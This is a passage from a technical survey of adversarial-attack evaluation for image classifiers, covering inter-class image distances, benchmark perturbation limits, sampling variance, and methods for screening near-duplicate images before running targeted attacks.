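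*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more than two classes, where checking pairs of images is no longer enough. Take three images from three classes, each exactly 2e from the other two in L2. The midpoint of each pair is within e of both images, but no picture is within e of all three, because the point closest to all of them is about 1.15e from each. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels at each midpoint is right half the time. If the images are close enough for an attacker to turn all three into the same picture, the best possible accuracy drops to a third.

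Dai and colleagues recorded conflicts among pairs and larger groups of images, then used linear programming to find the best achievable accuracy. At an L2 limit of 3, CIFAR-10's training set had about 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change this bound.

Dai and colleagues also compared the bound, the lowest possible error, with that of the best classifiers whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers had an error of 0.6 at an L2 limit of 1.0 and 0.8 at a limit of 2.0. On MNIST, the errors were 0.27 at 1.52 and 0.44 at 2.0. They give the bound as 0 in all four cases. At least some of these zeros are probably rounded, since other researchers have found CIFAR-10 images of different classes only 3.61 apart, less than twice 2.0. A handful of such conflicts among 50,000 images would hardly affect the comparison.

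### Close in L2, far apart in L-infinity

The figure of 3.61 comes from *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* by Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020). They removed duplicate and corrupted images from several datasets and measured the smallest remaining distance between classes. The table converts their results to grey levels, the 255 steps between black and white in each colour channel. For L2, the table gives the root-mean-square difference over the whole picture.

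| Dataset | Images | Smallest L2 distance | Average difference, grey levels | Smallest L-infinity distance | Largest difference, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 3.03 | 28 | 0.88 | 224 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 | 2.00 | 18 | 0.36 | 92 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.07 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.61 | 17 | 0.27 | 69 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 5.24 | 12 | 0.27 | 69 |

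The smallest L2 and L-infinity distances in Tiny ImageNet may belong to different pairs of pictures. But no pair has an L-infinity distance below 69 grey levels, so the two pictures closest in L2 must differ by at least that much somewhere, even though their average difference is only 12. Two plain pictures with nearly matching backgrounds and different small objects would produce this pattern.

Risse and colleagues write that classifiers for CIFAR-10 have to trade accuracy against robustness once the L-infinity limit reaches about 0.25, where one image can turn into another. By the midpoint argument, conflicts begin at half the smallest distance, or about 0.135, which is still more than four times the usual limit of 0.031.

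Brunner's threshold of 25.89 allows an average difference of about 13 grey levels. The same average difference gives a threshold of 2.77 for CIFAR-10, and no two of these 10,000 images with different labels are that close. If they are the test set, as their number suggests, an attacker who searches it for starting images will find none within 2.77 of an image with a different label, apart from any duplicates that Risse and colleagues removed. A defence tested at 2.77 would still face conflicting requirements, because two images with different labels are 3.61 apart. That is less than twice the limit, so some points lie within 2.77 of both images, and no classifier can give those points both labels.

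For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, the rule gives a limit of 5.54. At least one pair is within that limit, but the result is hard to reconcile with Brunner's. Brunner found close images for four of 200 test pairs after roughly 10,000 comparisons. Tiny ImageNet has about 4.8 billion pairs of images with different labels, so at Brunner's rate nearly 2 million would be within 5.54. It would be very odd for so many to be below 5.54 and none below 5.24.

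Shrinking the pictures can't explain the difference, because it averages out fine detail and usually brings pictures closer together. Tiny ImageNet may contain fewer plain pictures, or Risse and colleagues may have removed some of the plainest as corrupted. If neither is true, plain pictures explain Brunner's four successes less well than they first appear to. We would need the distances and the pictures to find out.

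A stricter L2 limit changes what can count as a close image. A limit of 3 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels allows an average difference of

3 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 2 grey levels.

Two product photographs with identical white backgrounds and objects that differ by half the brightness range could differ on only 12 pixels under a limit of 3, but on almost 900 under Brunner's threshold. Few pairs fit within the limit of 3 except copies of the same photograph, perhaps with one saved again at high quality, and pairs of almost blank pictures.

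### The limits that leaderboards use

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the best-known public ranking of defences. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and its main leaderboard is for untargeted attacks. The table compares *RobustBench*'s perturbation limits, as of May 2026, with the smallest distances measured by Yang and colleagues and by Risse and colleagues.

| Dataset | Limit e | 2e | Smallest distance between classes | Best robust accuracy |
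|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.61 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 0.063 | Not measured | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 0.031 | 0.180 (Restricted ImageNet) | 59.68% |

RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet, the setting in which Brunner's close images appeared. Its L2 limit for CIFAR-10 allows an average difference of 2.3 grey levels, similar to what a limit of 3 allows on larger images. Where measurements exist, images from different classes are several times too far apart to conflict, except for copies with different labels. Close images therefore cannot explain why the best defences still fail on a quarter or more of the images under the L-infinity limits.

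The limits are not safe to use on every dataset. The two closest traffic sign images with different labels are 0.90 apart in L2 distance. This is less than twice RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5, so no classifier could be robust on both images at that limit.

Distances between dataset images can also make the ceiling on robustness look too high, because they cover only the images that someone collected. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking. Based on how robustness grew with network size and training data, they predicted that it would level off near 90%, although the classes are far enough apart to allow almost 100%.

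To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their network misclassified. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label them, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people chose the same class, which differed from the original label. If an attack alters a picture of a horse so that people see another animal, it has changed the correct answer, just as swapping in a close image with a different label does.

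If people labelled all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. That assumption favours the human score, and three colleagues are a small sample. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Conflicts between unaltered CIFAR-10 images could not justify nearly so large a correction at this limit.

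## How much results depend on which images are attacked

Close images are only one reason an attack's score depends on the test set. Some photographs are much easier to attack than others, and some classes are so similar that a small disturbance moves a picture from one to the other. Both effects can change a success rate by more than the two percentage points that close images could account for in Brunner's experiment. But using larger sets reduces the chance differences between them without reducing the share of close images.

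### Easy and hard photographs

Researchers rarely have the resources to attack all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, so they usually draw a sample from the images that the classifier labels correctly and treat those images as interchangeable. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. When they grouped 25 earlier ImageNet studies by sample size, 1,000 images seemed to be the most common choice.

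The researchers began with the 19,025 validation images (38%) that seven different networks all label correctly. They ran three attacks that need full access to a network: PGD, CW (named after Carlini and Wagner) and MI-FGSM, which is similar to PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next. Each attack altered an image to fool one network, and the researchers checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six. The attacks aimed at random target classes, but any wrong label from another network counted as a successful transfer. PGD and MI-FGSM could change each colour value by up to 38 out of 255, a generous limit.

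Seven networks form 42 ordered pairs, so an attack on one image can transfer up to 42 times. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 more than 25 times. For about half of the images (9,615), at least one network changed its label without an attack, when the researchers only added random noise or made the whole picture lighter or darker. That count is high partly because the researchers tested each image on seven networks with several rounds of noise and dozens of brightness levels.

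A network's own scores partly predict which images are easy to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability by the highest, so a ratio near 1 means that two labels are almost equally likely. They took images altered to fool a large Vision Transformer and tested them on AlexNet, an older network. With the PGD attack, 34.2% of the images also fooled AlexNet on average, but the rate was 1.7% for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios and 88.2% for the tenth with the highest.

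### How far random samples differ

To see how much a typical study's results depend on its sample, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images from the full set of 19,025. The average sample closely matched the full set. They report that the lowest and highest samples differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer success, 1.01 in L2 distance and 0.03 in L-infinity distance. In the AlexNet example, success ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%.

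These are the extremes of 10,000 samples, and ordinary chance explains most of the range. If an attack succeeds on a share p of all images, its success rate on n random ones has a standard deviation of about

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.342 × 0.658 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points. The lowest and highest of 10,000 such samples should lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which is 11.5 points. The observed range was 12.3. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by less than two points.

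Even so, when two studies use different samples of images, a gap of up to about four points between their attacks could easily be due to chance.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 attacks, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and found that success rates and average query counts hardly changed from set to set. The ranking of the attacks also held. They plot the deviations without printing the numbers, but they do derive an upper limit:

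standard deviation of the average ≤ M / (2√C),

where M is the largest possible result for one image and C is the number of images. For a success rate, M is 1, so with 1,000 images the limit is 1.6 percentage points. For query counts with a budget of 10,000, it is 158 queries.

The two studies therefore agree. Ozbulak and colleagues report the range and Zheng and colleagues report the standard deviation, so similar variation looks alarming in the first paper and negligible in the second. The range grows with the number of samples. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would typically be about 3.5 points for five samples and 11.5 points for 10,000.

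Results for single images vary far more. By the same formula, the standard deviation of one image's query count can be as high as 5,000, about 32 times the limit for an average over 1,000 images. Zheng and colleagues compared five images from each class and found large differences. Some images withstood every attack or took very many queries. The researchers mapped the labels around a few of these and found that the nearest change of label was far away, whereas easy images had several other classes nearby.

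Leaving out unusual images makes samples more alike, but not always by much. Ozbulak and colleagues removed the quarters of images with the lowest and highest probability ratios. For PGD images made on the smaller of two Vision Transformers and tested on the larger, the range fell from 12.5 points to 7.6. For images made on the larger and tested on the smaller, it fell only from 12.3 to 10.1. This filter would not reliably remove images that closely resemble others, because the ratio depends on the network's scores for the attacked image, not on the image's distance from other photographs.

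### Close classes in untargeted attacks

In a second study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) looked at which wrong labels the altered pictures received. They used the same 19,025 images and the 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from CW. In 71% of cases, the new label was already among the tested network's top five for the original photograph. The first of those five was the correct label, so for each of these examples the new label was one of only four of the 999 wrong classes. About 60% of all the examples received one of the top two wrong labels.

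Most of the new labels were also similar in meaning to the originals. The researchers used ImageNet's class hierarchy to count how often the new label stayed within the same broader group. The last column below shows how often a random wrong label would do so.

| Group | Classes in the group | Adversarial examples that stayed in the group | Expected with random wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
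| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

An untargeted attack that changes the label from one brown dog breed to another is comparable to a targeted attack that succeeds at its first query. Both meet the formal rule for success with much less work than the rule seems to demand. The targeted attack starts from a close image, whereas the untargeted attack relies on a close class, meaning one that the classifier already ranks just below the correct class for the attacked image. The untargeted attack uses no second photograph and, unlike the targeted one, still has to alter the picture slightly.

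Close images and close classes also need different remedies. Removing close images from a test set would leave the dog breeds as easy to confuse as before. Choosing the target class at random avoids nearly all close classes, since a random target has only a 4 in 999 chance of being one of the four runners-up, but it doesn't remove close images. Brunner's experiment used random targets, and four attacks still succeeded on the first query.

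Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether a label that moves to a similar class should count as an adversarial success or as a plausible mistake. They contrast confusing two dog breeds with misreading a road sign and causing an accident. Some of the new labels may be correct, since ImageNet has overlapping class names. But the networks had labelled all of these photographs correctly before the attack, so the attack does harm an application that needs the exact breed. The 71% applies only to pictures that transferred between networks, and attacks that query the classifier directly could give a different figure.

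In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) tested attacks that use the classifier's scores, running them against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. Within 10,000 steps, two untargeted attacks, SimBA and a version of Square Attack, succeeded on 43% and 81% of the images. When the researchers steered the search towards a random wrong class, the success rates fell to 14% and 53%.

They then ran each attack untargeted briefly before aiming it at the leading wrong class. Success rose to 70% for SimBA and 94% for Square Attack. The leading wrong class was the one ranked second for the original photograph in every SimBA run and in 64% of Square Attack runs. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to ten points either way, but SimBA's gain of 27 points is too large to attribute to chance, especially because both versions attacked the same images.

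The choice of target class also affects how often targeted attacks succeed. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, compared the most and least similar target classes for five attacks on three networks. When they measured similarity with the WordNet dictionary, attacks succeeded on average 56% of the time with the most similar targets and 44% with the least similar. For CW on the network EfficientNetV2, the rates were 30% and 4%, while PGD succeeded almost every time with both. In Brunner's experiment, close images likewise mattered most to the weakest attacks.

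### What a stable average can hide

Researchers commonly attack the same images every time to make results easier to compare. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, uses one validation image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen once with a fixed random seed and shared by all the networks. An unusually easy sample raises the success rates of all the attacks, so it distorts comparisons between them less, but the rates themselves can still be too high.

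A larger sample reduces chance variation but not this kind of bias. Suppose that an attack has a reported success rate of 35%, like the plain Boundary Attack in Brunner's thesis, and that 2% of random test pairs have a close image. Removing those pairs lowers the rate by the same amount whatever the sample size:

| Random test pairs | Expected pairs with a close image | 95% margin from chance, percentage points | Fall when close pairs are removed, percentage points |
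|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | ±6.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | ±3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 200 | ±0.9 | 1.3 |

The bias is much smaller than the sampling uncertainty with 200 pairs, but larger with 10,000. The true share of close images may well be below 2%, in which case the bias would exceed the sampling uncertainty only in a larger sample.

Repeating the experiment on fresh random samples does not reveal the problem. Five sets of 1,000 pairs would each contain about 20 close pairs, give or take four or five, so all five success rates would be too high by about the same amount, and their agreement would show only that the sampling was consistent.

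One plot in *BlackboxBench* helps show how stable such a bias can be. It records zero queries for any image on which a score-based attack could not start, presumably because ResNet-50 had already mislabelled it. The network labels 76% of the validation set correctly, so about 240 of every 1,000 random images would have a query count of zero. The average query count over all 1,000 would be about a quarter too low in every sample and would hardly vary between samples. Zheng and colleagues avoid this bias in their success rates by counting only images that the network labels correctly before the attack.

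An average can also hide large differences between images. Tariolle and Yger attacked 50 images on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. In the untargeted runs, the attack failed on 22 images and took between 100 and 5,000 steps on only nine or ten, so it succeeded on about 18 in fewer than 100 steps. The overall success rate of 56% does not show how many successes came this quickly. The attack had to alter these images, so it did not succeed at the first query, but a group of close images would be just as hard to detect from the overall rate.

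The distance limit for counting an attack as successful also affects the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that an attack can do well at one limit and badly at another, and describes curves that show results over a range of limits. The number of close images also depends on the limit. For targeted attacks that query the classifier, *BlackboxBench* allows an L2 distance of 3, compared with Brunner's 25.89. Its test pairs therefore probably include very few close images, so its stable averages are not evidence that close images are rare at looser limits.

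## Finding and excluding close images before an attack is run

An experimenter can find every close image before running an attack, because the definition depends only on the images, their labels and the success threshold. No published evaluation of an attack appears to include this check, so the screening steps and exclusion rules below are inferred from the definition. But the methods for finding near-duplicates are established, and several research groups have measured their error rates, though mostly on images unlike ImageNet's.

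### Screening by distance

1. List the pictures that the attack can start from, such as ImageNet's validation set, and note the success threshold.
2. Resize, crop and scale every picture exactly as the attack does.
3. For each test pair, calculate the distance from the attacked image to every available picture of the target class.
4. Flag each picture whose distance is at or below the threshold.
5. Run the classifier on the flagged pictures. Any that receive the target label would give an attack a success at its first query.
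6. Save the smallest distance for every pair, including pairs with no flagged picture.

The second step matters because two photographs can be close in one experiment and far apart in another. For example, cropping to the centre may remove the white margins that made them similar. The saved distances let readers apply a stricter or looser threshold without repeating the work.

With 1,000 pairs and 50 pictures per class, the third step requires computing 50,000 distances. For pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, that is about 13 billion subtractions, a small job for a desktop computer. If the attack uses the classifier's labels instead of ImageNet's, as Brunner's did, the experimenter first has to classify the whole collection and group the pictures by those labels.

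It is also feasible to compare all 50,000 validation images with one another, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs. The work goes much faster with the identity

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y),

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching colour values. The computer calculates ‖x‖² once per picture. It can then compare one block of 1,000 pictures with another in a single matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. There are 50 blocks and 1,275 combinations of blocks, counting each block with itself. The total is roughly 700 trillion operations, a minute or two for a processor that does ten trillion per second, plus the time to load the pictures. The resulting list of close pairs would serve every later experiment with the same picture size and preprocessing, whatever its target classes.

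The identity subtracts large numbers to obtain a small one, so rounding errors can matter. The common 16-bit number format is unsuitable because its largest value, 65,504, is below the ‖x‖² of an all-white picture, 268,203. It is safer to use 32-bit numbers and recalculate distances near the threshold by subtracting one image from the other directly.

L-infinity has no such identity, but an L2 search can still reduce the number of pairs to check. Any two images of this size that are within 0.05 in L-infinity are also within 25.89 in L2, so the experimenter can find the pairs within 25.89 in L2 and then compute the L-infinity distance of each.

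If the attacker searches the training set, 1,000 test pairs need about 1.3 million distances. Comparing the entire validation and training sets takes 64 billion, and a first pass on smaller pictures then saves time. Suppose that x′ and y′ are versions of x and y in which each pixel is the average of an 8-by-8 block. Averaging can only cancel differences, so

‖x − y‖ ≥ 8‖x′ − y′‖.

If the right-hand side exceeds the threshold, the pair cannot be close, and the computer can discard it after a 64th of the arithmetic.

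### Near-duplicates that pixel distance misses

A near-duplicate can spoil a test pair even when it is far outside the threshold. If the attacked image is labelled "loudspeaker" and another photo of the same equipment appears under the target class, "CD player", the target label is probably correct for both, as with overlapping classes. Finding such pairs requires methods that can match photos despite crops and changes of angle.

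The method of finding close images that takes the least computation is a perceptual hash. The common version, pHash, shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, describes it as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the 64 coarsest. Each pattern gives one bit, set by whether its strength is above or below the median, and the number of differing bits measures how unlike two pictures are. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of pictures for training image generators, reports that pHash removed about 21.6 million images as duplicates. It handled mild recompression, resizing and small overlays, but not mirror images, crops and colour shifts.

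pHash also matched unrelated pictures, including small objects on uniform backgrounds and products on white, such as a shoe and a memory card. In a search for copies these are errors. In a search for close images they are good candidates, so an experimenter should measure their pixel distance before discarding them. The hash cannot replace that measurement, because it ignores how strong each pattern is. A faint object and a bold one can share a code and still be far apart in pixels.

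The hash's main weakness is cropping. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested whether several methods could find the original of an altered picture among 98,985 images. After a central crop that kept 70% of each side, a hash called PDQ never ranked the original first. General-purpose features from a small DINOv2 network ranked it first 91% of the time, and SSCD, a network trained specifically to recognise copies, did so 98% of the time. All the methods were almost perfect on compression, rescaling and changes of colour or brightness. *MONET* describes hashes as less reliable under colour changes, perhaps because the changes it describes were larger.

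Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows at matching positions in two images. It should recognise a slightly altered copy that still lines up with the original, but a shift or crop misaligns the windows. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) tested SSIM, pHash and SelfClean on photographs of skin conditions, many of which were thumbnails or second shots of one another. SSIM ranked a random duplicate pair above a random pair of different pictures 49% of the time and pHash 51%, where guessing would give 50%. SelfClean, which learns its features from the dataset being checked, reached 92%.

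This comparison probably makes the two pixel-based methods look worse than they are. The researchers had chosen the pairs with DINO, an earlier network of the same family as DINOv2, so a network would tend to rate even the pairs of different pictures as similar. To check for bias, they had experts judge 450 more pairs that other methods had rated as similar. None of the 300 pairs from pHash or SSIM were duplicates, compared with 26 of the 150 from another network. This result supports the ranking, at least for photographs of skin.

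Learned features also produce false matches. *MONET* used SSCD with a similarity threshold of 0.75. In an earlier test, about 90% of matches at that threshold were genuine. However, SSCD gave a similarity of 0.92 to two bar charts with the same design but entirely different data. On ImageNet, pages and packaging with a shared layout might cause the same problem.

Features that rank copies well may still work poorly for automatically deciding what counts as a copy. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) compares the share of copies that networks find when 90% of their matches must be correct. DINO found 6.8%, while SSCD found 38.3%, or 63.1% with adjusted scores. A version of the paper's own method that examines both pictures together found 75.4%. General features group pictures by content, so two different photographs of the same kind of dog can score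 as high as a photograph and its crop.

| Method | What it finds well | What it misses or confuses | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Every close image | Crops, mirror images, second shots | Exact by definition |
| Perceptual hash | Recompressed and resized copies | Misses crops; matches unrelated plain pictures | 0% for PDQ on a crop to 70% of each side |
| SSIM | Slightly altered copies that line up | Crops and shifted shots | No better than guessing on skin photographs |
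| General features | Crops and similar scenes | Confuses copies with similar subjects | 91% for DINOv2 on the same crop |
| Copy-detection features | Crops, overlays, recoloured copies | Matches different pictures with one layout | 98% for SSCD on the same crop |

### Checking the candidates by eye

Because each method makes different errors, researchers often find candidate pairs with a permissive search and then check them with a stricter one. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, did this for 400,000 scanned documents. For each test page, they found the ten training pages with the most similar features. They accepted a pair only if a second program matched at least 100 points on the two pages and the recognised text was similar enough. Of 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, 403 were true matches. The method accepted 82.9% of these and none of the other pairs.

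Its real miss rate is probably higher than the remaining 17.1%, because all 1,472 pairs came from the first search, and the figure leaves out any duplicates that search never proposed. The text check would also be useless for most ImageNet photographs, although point matching might help.

Kisel and colleagues searched ImageNet with DINOv2 after finding CLIP unsatisfactory, and they set a permissive threshold to avoid losing true matches before reviewing the results by hand. Even an automatic search with a low false-match rate would need such a review. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* uses a strict setting of one false match per ten million pairs. At that rate, comparing all the validation images with each other would produce about 125 false matches, whereas Kisel and colleagues found only 26 groups of near-duplicates among those images.

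People agree well on what counts as a duplicate. Three dermatologists who checked a sample for Gröger and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.91 on duplicates, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.42 on whether a diagnosis was clearly wrong. One reviewer may therefore be enough to decide whether two images are copies, while several are needed to judge whether the target label also fits the attacked image. The panel that Vasudevan and colleagues used for disputed ImageNet labels is a possible model. Its five members voted separately, discussed every image on which they disagreed and then took the majority view. The discussion helped because sometimes only one member had noticed the decisive detail.

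Reviewers do not have to check all 1.25 billion pairs. Gröger and colleagues showed them only each picture and its nearest neighbour, merged the confirmed duplicates into groups, and repeated the process with the nearest pictures outside each group. They proved that this takes at most one judgement per picture, provided that every picture is nearer to its duplicates than to any other picture. Distances between real image features do not always meet this condition, so the procedure can miss some duplicates.

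Checking for close images takes even fewer judgements when the attack is targeted. For each test pair, the experimenter can find the target-class picture with the most similar features. The experimenter can then review these pictures in order of similarity and stop after a long run of unrelated ones, as Barz and Denzler did for CIFAR. With 1,000 test pairs, there are at most 1,000 pictures to view, which takes under three hours at ten seconds each. Searching only the target class also prevents a copy with the target label from being missed because a copy with the attacked image's own label is more similar.

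### What to do with a flagged pair

The simplest remedy is to drop both images in a close pair. This makes the sample somewhat smaller and, more importantly, changes what the test set represents. If most close images are plain, removing them leaves a slightly busier set of pictures, and the results will apply to that set.

Removing a few unusual images can noticeably change measured accuracy. When Kisel and colleagues removed the validation images with exact copies, fewer than 900 of the 50,000, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2 rose from 85.56% to 86.57%. Those images had conflicting labels, so the network often got them wrong. Removing only the near-duplicates, which mostly had consistent labels, raised accuracy by just 0.03 percentage points.

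Redrawing the target keeps every attacked photograph in the test. The experimenter picks another random class, calculates 50 more distances, and repeats this until the pair has no close image. However, the targets are then no longer completely random. A photograph of a nail on white might never have "safety pin" as its target, although a real attacker could choose it. The results also can't be compared directly with earlier ones on the original pairs.

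A third option is to keep the pair but forbid starting images closer than a minimum distance. If the minimum equals the success threshold, this achieves little, because an attack that starts just outside the threshold can soon get inside, as Brunner's run from a distance of 29.51 did within 500 queries. A larger minimum would work better, but any value is arbitrary, and the rule takes away an advantage that a real attacker would have. It also doesn't help compare defences, because any classifier that recognises the close image remains vulnerable on that pair.

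Finally, the experimenter can keep all the images and report the first-query success rate. This leaves the test set and the attack unchanged, and readers can use the rate to apply the correction formula to any attack that starts from the closest image. The rate is not enough to correct results for attacks that start elsewhere, because they may succeed on only some of the affected pairs, or to calculate an exact corrected median. For both, readers need the list of affected pairs and the query count for each.

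Redrawing seems the best choice for a new set of test pairs, since it removes the problem with little extra work. For an existing set, printing results with and without the affected pairs is better. Larson and Leach report their classifiers' scores both on all 40,000 test pages and on the 25,923 with no detected duplicate in the training set, and give the number of pages for each condition.

The experimenter has to fix the rule before running any attack, whichever remedy they choose, and the rule should not depend on the attacks' results. An experiment that compares several classifiers should exclude the same pairs for all of them, even where only one classifier recognises the close image. Otherwise the classifiers would be tested on different pairs.

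### A worked example

Suppose that an experiment has 100 test pairs and one classifier. The experimenter decides in advance to drop every pair with a close image that the classifier gives the target label. Screening takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 distances and flags four pictures within 25.89. (All the results in this example are invented.)

| Attacked image | Target class | Distance | Label the classifier gives the flagged picture | What a reviewer sees | Decision |
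|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail | Safety pin | 21.3 | Safety pin | Two small objects on white | Drop |
| Airship | Parachute | 24.9 | Parachute | Two objects in a pale sky | Drop |
| Loudspeaker | CD player | 11.8 | CD player | Two versions of one photograph | Drop |
| Envelope | Paper towel | 18.6 | Envelope | Two white objects on white | Keep |

The envelope pair stays because the classifier mislabels the paper towel, so an attack cannot start from that picture. The first-query success rate is 3%.

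The experimenter then tests two attacks. Attack A starts from the closest picture of the target class, so it succeeds immediately on all three dropped pairs. Attack B starts from the attacked image and succeeds on one of the three, after more than 500 queries.

| Result | All 100 pairs | Without the three dropped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, success within 500 queries | 10 (10.0%) | 7 (7.2%) |
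| Attack B, success within 500 queries | 8 (8.0%) | 8 (8.2%) |
| Attack A, success within 5,000 queries | 60 (60.0%) | 57 (58.8%) |
| Attack B, success within 5,000 queries | 55 (55.0%) | 54 (55.7%) |
| Attack A, median queries | 3,800 | 3,900 |
| Attack B, median queries | 4,500 | 4,460 |

At 500 queries, A leads when all the pairs are counted, but B leads by one success on the 97 that remain after exclusion. One success is too small a difference to show that B is better. But because exclusion can change which attack leads, the exclusion rule has to be set before the attacks are run. Otherwise, an experimenter could look at both results and publish the one that favoured a preferred attack.

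### How SCOOTER selected its images

The nearest published precedent concerns a different kind of attack. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied untargeted attacks that have no limit on pixel distance, such as recolouring a wall, and asked 346 people whether the results looked modified. For this they needed unaltered photographs that the classifier got right and that did not already look edited. They selected them from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in three steps:

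1. Using the corrected labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, they removed pictures that show no ImageNet object or more than one. This left 39,394.
2. They kept up to five pictures per class that their classifier, a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, labelled correctly with the highest confidence. This left 4,951.
3. They inspected these by eye for watermarks, filters, borders and other signs of editing, aiming for three clean pictures per class. After some cropping and replacement they had 2,966.

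The first step removes two kinds of false success. An image that contains no ImageNet object is misclassified whatever the attack does. When an image contains several such objects, an attack can be counted as successful for changing the label from one correct answer to another.

Researchers who study adversarial attacks widely use the image set from a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Fazlija and colleagues considered this set but rejected it for three reasons. Some of its images are edited or look edited. They wanted originals that the classifier easily labels correctly, so that attackers would not get some successes "for free". They also considered it unrealistic that such sets usually force all images to one size.

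The second reason resembles the problem of close images, since in both cases the attack's success comes from the test set. But none of the three steps compares images with each other, so they would not detect close images or duplicates. Such comparisons were unnecessary for untargeted attacks that start from the original photograph.

Their definition of an adversarial example, however, would exclude close images. People must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and the classifier must give it a different one. An unaltered photograph of a lion meets neither condition when the original shows something else. An experimenter could apply the same two conditions to attacks with a distance limit, and would need people to check only the successes that look doubtful, starting with those at the first query.

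A drawback of the selection is that attacks probably succeed less often on SCOOTER's pictures than on ordinary ones. Ozbulak and colleagues found that attacks transfer far less often from pictures that a network classifies confidently.

A targeted attack that drew its starting images only from this set would have about three candidates per class instead of 50. Close images should therefore be much rarer, unless selecting confidently classified pictures favoured single objects on plain backgrounds. Comparing every pair of the 2,966 pictures would take about 4.4 million distance calculations, and the pictures would need resizing first because most keep their original dimensions.
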